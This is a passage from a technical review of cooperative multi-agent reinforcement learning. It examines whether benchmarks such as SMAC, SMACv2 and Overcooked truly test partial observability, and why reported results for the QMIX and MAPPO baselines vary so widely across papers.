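Kafadar and colleagues tested this on five MPE tasks. The weighting made little difference where the original predictor already coordinated the team well. When that predictor broke down under heavy message loss, the weighted version raised mean returns by more than 20 per cent on average and cut their variance by 64.7 per cent. The benefit appeared mainly when fewer than 40 per cent of messages arrived. A possible drawback is that the weighted predictor learns least about the steps after a teammate's mistake,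 when accurate predictions may be especially useful.

### Communication and shared memory

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer processes a window of past inputs directly, so an early observation in the window does not have to be preserved through many updates of a memory vector. Anything outside the window is lost, and like any form of memory, a transformer can use only what the agent has received.

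*SRMT* (2025) gives each agent a memory vector and, at every step, uses a transformer to let every agent read all of the vectors. The method targets pathfinding, where many agents must reach their goals without blocking one another. Because it combines memory with communication, a win over recurrent MAPPO or QMIX could come from either. Separating their effects would require a version in which each agent can read only its own memory.

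Comparisons between recent communication methods and silent baselines have the same problem. *M2I2* (2025) reports that QMIX without communication struggles in a predator-prey task where most communicating methods do well. This result could reflect a large sharing gap, or a learning gap that messages happen to make easier to close.

The distinction matters in Hallway, another common test for communication. Each agent starts at a random place in its own corridor, sees only its own position, and must reach a common goal at the same moment as the others. M2I2 quickly reaches a win rate of 100 per cent, while many other methods fail. But if agents can stand still and the time limit is long enough, they need no messages. Each can walk to the end of its corridor, wait, and enter the goal at a step fixed in advance. A recurrent network can do this by counting steps. Under those conditions $J_{\text{dec}}$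 equals $J_{\text{pool}}$, so a team that fails without communication has failed to learn this kind of strategy.

Evidence from SMACv2 is thinner. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports win rates of 26.0 per cent for QMIX and 17.7 per cent for MAPPO in five-against-five Protoss battles, after about three million steps. The communication method it compares them with trained for far fewer steps, and the paper warns against reading the figures as a ranking.

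*Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on QMIX and uses communicating agents to tutor agents that will later act without messages. This approach could help separate the causes of failure. If the tutored agents outperform ordinary QMIX agents with the same observations, the difference is a learning gap that better training has closed. Any advantage the tutors still have gives only an upper estimate of the performance lost by not communicating, since the tutored agents may still have more to learn.

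## Whether the standard benchmarks test partial observability

Hidden information can explain a failure only if it matters to the task. In a SMAC battle no agent sees the whole map, but this doesn't hurt the team if it can win by making the same moves every time, or if each agent's current observation contains all it needs. To test whether hidden information matters in a benchmark, researchers have taken observations or memory away from agents and compared the scores. They have also measured what trained agents' actions depend on.

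### Winning battles by the clock

If nothing in a task is random, a fixed sequence of actions can be optimal. Ellis and colleagues used this fact to test SMAC. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that saw only the time step and their own identifier, and so could learn little more than a schedule of actions, known as an open-loop policy. They compared these agents with ones that received the usual observations plus the time step. MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixer saw the state in both cases. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not fully solved.

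| Maps | Result of the open-loop policies |
|---|---|
| bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z | MAPPO did as well as with observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | high win rates, but clearly below normal policies |
| 2c_vs_64zg | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| MMM2 | QMIX did well |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m | neither method learned a good policy |

If a new method loses battles on 3s5z, hidden information is a poor explanation, because a team can win there almost without looking.

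The open-loop agents still received SMAC's list of available actions, which reveals when an enemy is within range. A policy that ranks attacking above advancing will therefore advance until an enemy comes within range and then fire, at a step that can vary between battles. The experiment shows that agents on many maps need little beyond the timestep and this list, but it doesn't show that the timestep alone is enough.

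On the last four maps, agents have to observe the battle, but they don't necessarily have to remember it. Yu and colleagues' MAPPO agents won nearly every battle on corridor without memory, so they had little need for information beyond what they could see at a given moment.

### Predicting team values from the time step

Ellis and colleagues also asked how much QMIX's team value depends on what happens in the battle. For each map, they recorded about 12,000 episodes from each of three trained QMIX teams. They then trained a new QMIX network to reproduce the original team values with some or all features of the state and observations set to zero. When every feature was set to zero, the new network had little information except the number of steps that had passed.

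The table gives the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) as a percentage of the average team value.

| Map | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden | Open-loop policy learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 | yes |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 | yes |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 | with QMIX only |
| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 | no |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 | no |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 | no |
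| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 | no |

Ellis and colleagues take the low errors as further evidence that SMAC lacks randomness and meaningful partial observability. They reason that all agents know the time step, so if the time step determined the team value, the agents could all follow the same central policy.

The results for corridor show why this does not follow. The error there is only 7.8 per cent, yet no open-loop policy learned to win. To act well, an agent must know which action is better, and the differences between actions can be much smaller than the values themselves. The average team value on corridor is 7.0 and the error is 0.55, which is too large to rank two actions whose values differ by 0.3. The recorded episodes also come from competent teams, whose battles tend to be similar. A network can learn how much more reward such a team will collect after 20 steps without learning what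 to do when a battle goes differently.

The added error from hiding everything also doesn't reliably distinguish maps where open-loop QMIX succeeded from maps where it failed. It is 5.4 percentage points on 2c_vs_64zg, where QMIX succeeded, and about 4 on corridor, where it failed. The open-loop results are better evidence because those policies had to win battles.

### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 makes three changes to prevent agents from memorising a schedule.

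- **Teams:** The program draws each unit at random from three types belonging to one of the game's three races. With equal numbers, both sides get the same types.
- **Starting positions:** In some battles the two sides start as mirror images of each other. In others, the enemies surround the agents' team along four diagonals.
- **Ranges:** SMAC gave every unit type the same sight and attack range. SMACv2 uses the game's own values, with a minimum attack range of 2.

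Open-loop MAPPO then failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where normal MAPPO and QMIX did well. Hiding everything also increased the regression error more on SMACv2, by at least 12 percentage points on the maps that Ellis and colleagues tested, compared with at most 7 on the SMAC maps.

These results show that agents in SMACv2 must respond to what they see, but not that unseen information matters. Even if every agent could see the whole battlefield, an open-loop policy would still fail because teams and positions are randomised. Ellis and colleagues recognise this, so they added the extended partial observability challenge as a separate test. A low score on ordinary SMACv2 could therefore mean either that the agents lacked information or that they failed to learn how to fight many different battles.

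### Conventions in place of inference

Agents that train together can also settle on conventions, which are arbitrary agreements that work as long as everyone keeps to them, such as driving on the left. These conventions fix what each agent will do, so an agent that doesn't infer its teammates' behavior from observations can score as well as one that does.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a task to show this. In their Prediction Game, four agents sit in a ring, and each sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. At every step, each agent chooses one of four actions and predicts what each of the other three agents will choose. The team's reward is the accuracy of these predictions. The task seems to require each agent to model its teammates, including the one it never sees.

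They trained IPPO agents with separate networks, with and without memory, in ten runs each. They also trained "blind" agents that received no input, not even the time step or their own last action. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

| Team | Recurrent | Memoryless | Recurrent, blind | Memoryless, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four agents that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
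| two of them replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents scored about 9, compared with about 10 for the agents with observations. Blind agents can score this well if each keeps to a habitual action and the others learn to predict it. The agents with observations had hardly learned to use them, since their actions were only weakly related to what they saw or remembered.

The drop below 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that had learned to read their old partners could also fail with unfamiliar ones. Blind agents did almost as well as sighted ones before the replacement and no worse after it, which shows the lack of inference.

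Tessera and colleagues next trained new agents alongside two fixed partners from the start. A fixed partner repeats an action for a set number of steps and then moves to the next, for example 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. The starting point varies between episodes, so agents cannot rely on a schedule learned in advance. Recurrent agents learned to predict these partners. Memoryless agents did worse, because an agent that has just seen a 1 cannot tell whether another 1 or a 2 comes next, and blind agents failed. The same kind of recurrent network that had earlier ignored its observations could therefore use them when the task required it.

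Agents can rely on a convention learned in training if they will always work with the partners they trained with. But a high score on a task that allows such a convention does not show that agents can infer hidden information, and a new method's success on that task is little evidence of how well it handles partial observability.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

The same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) then examined the standard benchmarks systematically in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained recurrent and memoryless versions of both IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios with ten seeds (separately initialised training runs). They tuned the settings for each scenario and gave every agent its own networks. On the original Overcooked they ran only IPPO, because a central critic adds nothing when every agent sees everything.

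Their most direct measure is the gain from memory, the difference in average return between matched runs:

$$\Delta_{\text{mem}}=J(\text{recurrent})-J(\text{memoryless}).$$

They tested whether the median gain was above zero with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.

The other measures use mutual information. The entropy $\mathbb H(X\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$. The conditional mutual information

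$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\mathbb H(X\mid Z)-\mathbb H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

is the amount by which learning $Y$ as well reduces that uncertainty. In the table, $o_i$ and $a_i$ are agent $i$'s current observation and action, $h_i$ is its history including the current observation, and $h_i^-$ is its history up to the previous step. The symbol $m_i$ stands for a recurrent agent's memory vector or, for a memoryless agent, a short window of past observations.

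| Measure | Formula | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Observation relevance | $I(o_i;a_i)$ | How well does the current observation predict the action? |
| History relevance | $I(m_i;a_i\mid o_i)$ | What does the past add to that prediction? |
| Private information flow | $I(h_i;a_j\mid h_j)$ | Does agent $i$'s history help predict agent $j$'s action, beyond $j$'s own history? |
| Action coupling | $I(a_i;a_j\mid o_i,o_j)$ | Are simultaneous actions related beyond what both current observations explain? |
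| Directed action information | $I(h_i^-;a_j\mid h_j^-)$, averaged over steps | Does agent $i$'s past help predict agent $j$'s next action, beyond $j$'s own past? |

Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty about the action before the extra information, to get a share between 0 and 1. Estimates from limited data can be positive even when the variables are unrelated, so they also shuffle each agent's actions within an episode and recompute the measure. They count a result only if it exceeds the average of the shuffled versions. A scenario has a property if any agent shows it under any of the training configurations. They consider memory helpful only if the gain from it is significant and the recurrent policy's history relevance exceeds its shuffled average.

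| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
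| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Overcooked V2 hides some information from some of the cooks. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on these benchmarks rarely requires agents to use history and coordinate on private information. They find that MPE is the only suite where every scenario meets all the criteria.

The overall figure of 43 per cent depends on which scenarios are included. Five of the 37 are original Overcooked kitchens, where nothing is hidden for memory to recover. Without them, memory helped in 16 of 32. The results by suite are more informative, since memory helped in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios but in only one of the other 22. Even if memory made no difference in any of those 22, a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about one on average.

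### What the gain from memory measures

Memory may help even where the gain is not statistically significant. With ten pairs of runs, the test can miss a benefit that appears in eight pairs if the other two have the largest differences. In the Coordination Ring kitchen of Overcooked V2, the recurrent agents' median advantage of 30.6 points was not significant. Three of the five MaBrax robots had positive medians, but the gain was significant for only one.

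The more serious difficulty is that recurrent networks are harder to train. A recurrent policy can ignore its memory, so the best one is at least as good as the best memoryless policy, and any real disadvantage must come from training. On MaBrax's Ant, the recurrent agents' median return was 1,028 lower than the memoryless agents'. The measured gain from recurrence is the benefit of memory minus the return lost to harder training, so it can be near zero when both are small or when both are large.

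The original Overcooked gives an idea of how much memory can hurt performance, since its agents have no hidden information to remember. The median differences in its five kitchens were −220, −40, −36, 0 and 0. In Overcooked V2 they ranged from −61 to 31. Drops this large could easily mask a modest benefit from memory, so "none of eleven" is weak evidence that the hidden information in Overcooked V2 doesn't matter.

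A gain from memory also doesn't show that a task requires it, because memory may only have made the task easier to learn. In MPE's Speaker Listener task, memory added 14.8 points, the most of the three MPE tasks. But the speaker can send three signals, and if it repeats the one for the right landmark at every step, the listener has nothing to remember. In Simple Reference, memory raised the return by 6.5 points, although each agent sees the other's goal and can send messages about it throughout, and Tessera and colleagues themselves describe the learned behaviour as reactive.

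On SMAX's ports of the original SMAC maps, memory helped most on 2s3z, 3s5z and 8m, with median gains of 1.24, 1.17 and 1.13, and least on 6h_vs_8z, with a gain of 0.17. In the original SMAC, 2s3z and 3s5z were among the maps that open-loop MAPPO solved as well as normal MAPPO, while 6h_vs_8z was one of the four that required observations. If the gain measured how much hidden information matters, the order should be roughly reversed.

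One possible reason is that a recurrent network can count steps. An open-loop policy needs the time step as input, which a memoryless policy lacks unless its observation includes a clock. *JaxMARL* lists health, previous action, position, weapon cooldown and unit type among a SMAX agent's observations, but not the time step. Some of the advantage of recurrent agents may therefore come from following a schedule rather than inferring hidden information. Adding the time step to the memoryless agents' input would test this.

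The single-agent study *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* uses a stricter standard. A task is "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state outperform those with less and memory can make up part of the difference. The comparison with better-informed agents shows how much performance could improve with more information, which the audit's comparison does not show.

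### What the information measures pick up

A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its history relevance must be zero. The audit nevertheless reports positive values for memoryless policies. On Ant, the figure for IPPO is 0.46 without memory and 0.02 with it. Tessera and colleagues find history relevance above the shuffled average in all 37 scenarios and infer that trained policies universally encode some history, but part of the measured relevance must be estimation error.

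Shuffling the actions does not remove the estimator's error. The estimator compares each step with similar steps in the data, so it holds the current observation only roughly constant. Past observations resemble the current one and fill in some of the missing detail, which makes them look informative. Shuffling also breaks the link between the actions and the current observation, so the baseline lacks this spurious effect. The memoryless policies provide a better baseline. For IPPO on the five-unit SMACv2-style SMAX map, history relevance is 0.09 with memory and 0.07 without it.

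Private information flow has a deeper problem. Under decentralised execution, agent $j$ draws its action from a policy whose only input is $h_j$. For someone who already knows $h_j$, the teammate's history adds nothing to the prediction, so

$$I(h_i;a_j\mid h_j)=0$$

for every decentralised team on every task. The coin that only agent 1 sees illustrates this. If agent 1 signals the result, agent 2's history contains the signal and fully explains its answer. If agent 1 cannot signal, agent 2's answer does not depend on the coin. The measure is zero in both cases, although the information gets through in one and not in the other.

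The positive values in the audit must therefore come from the approximations used to compute them. Tessera and colleagues take the rise from one of five kitchens in Overcooked to nine of eleven in Overcooked V2 as validation, because the newer version was designed to hide information. The rise may reflect a real change in the observations or behaviour, but it cannot show that private information drives the agents' choices.

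Directed action information avoids this problem by leaving out agent $j$'s current observation. In the coin game, it is positive when agent 1 signals, because agent 1's last action predicts what agent 2 is about to see and say. However, it does not separate signalling from other kinds of dependence. For example, an agent's step into a teammate's path also helps predict the teammate's next move.

The rule for counting results is also lenient. A measure that contains only noise will exceed the average of its shuffled versions about half the time. With four training configurations and independent errors, it will do so in at least one configuration about 94 per cent of the time. According to the documentation of the group's software, *dec pomdp diagnostics* on PyPI, a measure must by default exceed the shuffled average by 0.01. Some of the positive results are barely larger than 0.01. In the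 original Overcooked, the audit finds action coupling in all five kitchens, with values between 0.01 and 0.02.

The PyPI page also warns that the measures describe statistical dependence under the trained policies, not causation or properties of the environment. For example, in a battle without randomness, a team with an open-loop policy, which follows a fixed schedule of actions, always sees the same things at the same times. Its observations can then predict its actions perfectly, even though the team never uses them to choose its actions.

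As their one check against behaviour, Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations of memoryless IPPO agents in two MPE tasks. Performance fell more in Simple Spread, where observation relevance was higher, than in Simple Reference. This is the expected direction, but two tasks are too few to establish a relationship.

### Two explanations for Hanabi

In two studies, Tessera and colleagues found that memory brought no significant benefit in Hanabi, a game that seems designed to test inference because players must work out their own cards from hints. They explained this differently each time. In 2025, they concluded that a team can solve the two-player game without using history, which makes it a poor test of memory. In 2026, they wrote that IPPO and MAPPO fail to make meaningful use of recurrent networks on this game, which suggests the problem is with the baselines.

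Some evidence supports the first explanation. The observation in the 2025 experiments included the entire discard pile, so agents did not have to remember which cards had been discarded, and Tessera and colleagues note that a different observation might require memory. Yu and colleagues' tuned versions of both methods averaged about 24 out of 25 with two players. If memoryless agents score close to 24, memory can add at most about one point.

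But a high average does not rule out the second explanation, because earning the remaining point may require remembering when and why a teammate gave a hint. The audit's median gain of 0.28 points fits either explanation. Testing agents trained by a method known to exploit history in Hanabi would help decide between them, as would using a version of the game whose observations leave out the discard pile.

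### SMAX and the claims for SMACv2

The 2025 study compared recurrent and memoryless IPPO on a single SMAX map, with five randomly drawn units per side. The recurrent agents did far better, and Tessera and colleagues credited SMACv2's changes with making the task depend on memory. But the two versions also differed in their training settings, including four epochs per batch for the memoryless agents and two for the recurrent ones. In the audit, the recurrent agents still did better after each version was tuned, with a median gain of 0.46 in the five-unit battles.

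Memory also helped on all nine SMAX ports of the original maps, where teams and positions are not random, and on several of them it helped by more than 0.46. The results therefore do not support crediting the redesign's random teams and positions with making memory useful.

The measure of memory also changed. In 2025, the mutual information between the recurrent network's memory and the action was measured at 33 per cent of the maximum possible. Much of this can come from the current observation, which also enters the memory vector. The audit's history relevance controls for the current observation, and it is 9 per cent for the same method in the five-unit battles. This lower figure is closer to what "memory" suggests, although the two figures use different denominators.

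Tessera and colleagues suggest that SMACv2's changes may not have increased meaningful partial observability as intended, because their audit found private information flow in two thirds of both the old and the new SMAX maps. Apart from the problem with the measure itself, the comparison includes only three new maps, so reclassifying one would change their share by 33 percentage points.

The old maps in SMAX also differ from those in SMAC, although *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) describes them as direct ports. *JaxMARL* uses StarCraft II's own sight and attack ranges on every map, which is one of the three changes SMACv2 introduced. Comparing the old maps with the SMACv2-style maps in SMAX therefore tests only the other two changes.

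Those two changes were meant to add randomness, and the failure of open-loop policies shows that SMACv2 has it. The extended challenge was meant to make hidden information matter to teammates, but neither of Tessera and colleagues' studies included it. They did not train QMIX either, and the open-loop policy that failed on SMACv2 was based on MAPPO. The evidence that QMIX uses its observations in these battles therefore comes from Ellis and colleagues' regression on its team values, and none of the three studies shows whether QMIX needs its memory.

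## Why papers report different results for the same baselines

Published scores for MAPPO and QMIX often depend more on the experimental setup than on the algorithm, so a reported failure may not need an explanation in terms of the algorithm. On the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, QMIX's reported win rate ranges from 0 to 93 per cent, and the best-known comparisons differ on which baseline is better.

### The main comparisons

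Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did about as well as QMIX or better on SMAC, and far better in football. Ellis and colleagues later found QMIX generally ahead on SMACv2, using the QMIX code from *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021). More recently, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents.

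| | SMAC, 2021 | Football, 2021 | SMACv2, 2022 | Extended benchmark, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | up to 10 million | 25 or 50 million | 10 million | 5 to 100 million |
| Runs per method | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Score | median win rate | mean success rate | mean win rate | mean return of each run's best policy |
| Code for the two methods | both by the same group | both by the same group | from two different groups | both from the EPyMARL library |
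| Usually ahead | MAPPO, or level | MAPPO | QMIX, or level | depends on the task |

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MAPPO and QMIX performed nearly equally on SMAC's easy maps. On 2s3z, for example, MAPPO won 100 per cent of battles and QMIX won 95.3 per cent. The gap was below 16 percentage points on 21 of the 23 maps. MAPPO's reputation for beating QMIX on SMAC therefore depends heavily on the other two maps, 6h_vs_8z (88.3 per cent for MAPPO, 9.4 for QMIX) and 27m_vs_30m (93.8 per cent for MAPPO, 39.1 for QMIX).

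On SMACv2, QMIX clearly outperformed MAPPO in two Protoss scenarios, 20 against 20 and 10 against 11. In the other scenarios, the two methods reached similar final results, but QMIX needed fewer steps. IPPO performed almost identically to MAPPO. MAPPO was still improving at 10 million steps in several of the larger battles, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that it might have overtaken QMIX with more training.

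In both studies, the method that performed better also had the more carefully prepared implementation. Yu and colleagues had worked out which settings and critic inputs suit MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues used a version of QMIX that Hu and colleagues had tuned extensively, but their MAPPO critic lacked the agent-specific input that Yu and colleagues recommend. Ellis and colleagues did search for good settings for both methods, so unequal preparation may not explain the whole difference in results.

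### QMIX fails at football with nothing hidden

In the football tasks, a small team tries to score against scripted opponents. MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts across six scenarios, and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent. In the scenario with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, MAPPO succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts and QMIX in 8 per cent.

Partial observability cannot explain this gap, because every agent observes the full state. Nor is value factorisation in general to blame, because CDS, which builds on the factorisation method QPLEX, succeeded in 58 to 94 per cent of attempts in five of the six scenarios, though in only 4 per cent from corners. CDS also adds an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the algorithm itself computes to encourage varied behaviour. It therefore differs from QMIX in both its mixer and its exploration, and the comparison does not show which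 of the two limited QMIX's performance.

Exploration may be one cause of the differences. In all of Yu and colleagues' experiments, QMIX reduced its share of random actions to 5 per cent over the first 50,000 steps. In football, those steps are at most 0.2 per cent of the training run. The hyperparameter search ranges they list for QMIX cover only MPE and SMAC, and do not include the length of exploration.

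They also ran 50 copies of the football game in parallel for MAPPO and one for QMIX. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so QMIX had as much data as MAPPO. With one copy and an update after every episode, QMIX made at least 125,000 updates in 25 million steps. That gave it plenty of opportunity to learn from its data, but the data may have contained few goals.

### The 2025 benchmark

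Papadopoulos and colleagues' results show no general winner. The table gives a selection, in which higher is always better.

| Task | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 3 agents | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Foraging, 20×20 grid, 5 agents | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Warehouse, smallest size, 4 agents | 0.00 | 17.1 |
| Spread, 4 agents | −1,278 | −971 |
| Spread, 8 agents | −6,414 | −5,926 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −3,462 | −494 |
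| Cooperative Pong | 199.6 | 13.2 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 0 | 280 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 300 | 0.3 |

In the foraging tasks, agents must find food and collect it together. In the warehouse, robots earn a reward only when they deliver a shelf. Pressure Plate requires agents to stand on plates that unlock rooms for their teammates.

The results do not consistently correspond to how much the agents can see. In Cooperative Pong, where each of the two players sees only its own half of the screen, QMIX nearly always keeps the ball in play while MAPPO fails. In Overcooked, agents normally see the whole kitchen, yet each method fails completely in a layout where the other earns rewards.

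Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value factorisation falls behind actor-critic methods as teams grow. The Pressure Plate results fit this, but in Spread QMIX's penalty is 32 per cent larger than MAPPO's with four agents and only 8 per cent larger with eight. In the foraging tasks, the grid and the amount of food grow with the team, so the number of agents may not be why value factorisation falls behind.

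The benchmark used EPyMARL's default settings for both baselines. Papadopoulos and colleagues justify this by saying that tuning made no significant difference in preliminary tests. But a setting that makes no difference on average can still determine whether a method ever finds the reward in a particular task. QMIX scored zero in the warehouse with the default settings, but this result doesn't establish whether it would succeed with others.

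Papadopoulos and colleagues' result for Overcooked's Coordination Ring also conflicts with earlier evidence. The ten algorithms with a reported score all earned close to zero after 100 million steps, whereas Baisero and colleagues' versions of VDN, QMIX and QFIX did adequately after 5 million. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the rewards in their version as sparse. Rewarding intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, would make the same kitchen much easier to learn, but other differences in the set-ups may also have contributed.

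### How far tuning moves QMIX

Hu and colleagues showed how much QMIX's performance on SMAC depends on its settings. They compared ordinary QMIX with a version that used the same tuned settings on every map and a version tuned separately for each map. The table lists their median win rates (%) beside those of Yu and colleagues.

| Map | MAPPO, 2021 comparison | QMIX, 2021 comparison | QMIX before tuning | QMIX, common settings | QMIX, tuned per map |
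|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 75.8 | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 39.1 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 9.4 | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| corridor | 100 | 84.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

When QMIX is tuned for each map, it equals or exceeds Yu and colleagues' MAPPO on all six. The large gaps on 6h_vs_8z and 27m_vs_30m are therefore not inherent to the two algorithms. This doesn't prove that QMIX is better, because the studies differ in how they summarise a run and possibly in the version of the game.

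Hu and colleagues tested the main changes one at a time.

| Change to QMIX | Effect | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp, with eight games in parallel | win rate on corridor up by 100 points | Adam's momentum helps the networks fit a fast supply of new data |
| Targets that combine several steps of real rewards, known as Peng's Q(λ) | faster learning, but worse results at λ = 0.9 | targets rely less on a value network that is still inaccurate |
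| Recurrent and mixing layers of 256 units instead of 64 | up by 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z | the wider recurrent layer can summarise more of the history |
| Exploration reduced over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | up by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z | agents try more joint actions before settling on a strategy |
| Fewer games in parallel | better final results for the same number of steps | more updates per step |

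QMIX learned more stably with its usual buffer of 5,000 episodes than with one of 20,000. In a larger buffer, more of the data comes from older policies. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a version of the study on ICLR Blogposts, adds that a smaller buffer also hurt performance.

These settings interact. Hu and colleagues' untuned QMIX used RMSProp with eight parallel games and never won on corridor. Yu and colleagues' QMIX used Adam, updated after every episode, and won 84.4 per cent of its battles there. The choice of optimiser could therefore explain much of the disagreement about corridor. Neither version explored for long, which could explain why both did badly on 6h_vs_8z, where longer exploration was important.

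Hu and colleagues chose most of the common settings by searching on 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but kept a separate exploration length of 500,000 steps for 6h_vs_8z. The result of 84 per cent on that map therefore depends on some map-specific tuning.

Tuning also improved other value-based methods. With tuned settings, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, weighted QMIX and an attention-based variant called Qatten all averaged between 90.5 and 94.9 per cent over nine SMAC maps and a predator-prey task, with QMIX scoring highest. The papers that introduced several of these methods had shown them beating QMIX. Hu and colleagues point out that the papers' results also conflicted with one another, as QPLEX outperformed QMIX in two of them and did worse in another.

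They also argue that monotonicity helps on SMAC. Their actor-critic method uses a monotonic mixer as its critic, although it does not require the constraint, and it learned more slowly when they removed it. They say this is because non-negative weights leave fewer functions to search through and SMAC's reward is easy to split between agents. They also say that results worsen steadily as the constraint is relaxed, but their own averages do not quite support this. VDN has the strictest constraint, and its average of 91.2 is below QPLEX's 92.5.

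### QMIX on one map

On the 6h_vs_8z map, six ranged units fight eight close-combat units, and the ranged units do best when they concentrate their fire. QMIX's published scores on this map run from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

| Reported by | Version of QMIX | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, citing the 2019 SMAC results | original | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues | before tuning | 0 |
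| Yu and colleagues | shorter training | 3.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | up to 10 million steps | 9.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | up to 10 million steps, extra mixer input | 39.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | common settings with longer exploration | 84 |
| Hu and colleagues | tuned for this map | 93 |

Hidden information and the monotonic mixer do not explain the 9.4, even though each agent sees only its surroundings and concentrating fire requires coordination. Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX did better with agents that still acted on their own histories and a mixer that was still monotonic. Even VDN, which can only add up utilities, reached 87 per cent with similar settings. A different version of the game does not explain the improvement either, because Hu and colleagues' untuned QMIX scored 0 in the same experiments.

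Even the effect of exploration length does not hold reliably from one paper to another. Training collapsed when Hu and colleagues extended exploration to a million steps. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same length on 6h_vs_8z and reports only a slight difference between QMIX and its own richer method. It attributes the small difference to nearly monotonic payoffs on SMAC.

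MAPPO's results on the map vary too. Yu and colleagues' best version won 88.3 per cent of battles, but only 11.4 per cent when each agent had its own networks. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that MAPPO made very slow progress on 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s_vs_5z, with results that varied widely between runs. It attributes this to poor sample efficiency, meaning that MAPPO needs too many steps to learn. Yet in the shorter of Yu and colleagues' two comparisons, MAPPO won 78.1, 93.8 and 98.4 per cent of battles on these maps respectively. Unless the 2026 runs were shorter still, the poor results probably came from how that paper configured MAPPO.

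### Unequal searches and unequal inputs

Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and may give a baseline only its default settings. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving MAPPO and QMIX hyperparameter searches of equivalent size. But the ranges they list for SMAC allow 1,728 combinations for MAPPO and far fewer for QMIX. They may have tried only some of the MAPPO combinations.

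What a hyperparameter search covers matters at least as much as how many settings it tries. The ranges listed for QMIX cover the learning rate, target-network updates, activation function and initial weights, but not the length of exploration, which Hu and colleagues found very important on 6h_vs_8z. A larger search over the same ranges would still leave the length of exploration untuned.

The methods can also receive different information during training. In their main SMAC comparison, Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic both the environment state and features specific to each agent, but gave QMIX's mixer only the environment state. They also tested a version of QMIX whose mixer received all agents' observations in addition to the state, while the agents had the same information as before when they acted. This raised QMIX's win rate from 9.4 to 39.8 per cent on 6h_vs_8z, but on corridor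 the rate fell from 84.4 to 81.2 per cent. The extra input therefore explains part of the gap between the methods on 6h_vs_8z but none of it on corridor.

### When the same map is a different task

StarCraft II receives updates that can change how units fight. Hu and colleagues used version 4.10 and warn that their results are not directly comparable with earlier ones from version 4.6. They did not run the same code on both versions, so the size of the version's effect on results is unknown.

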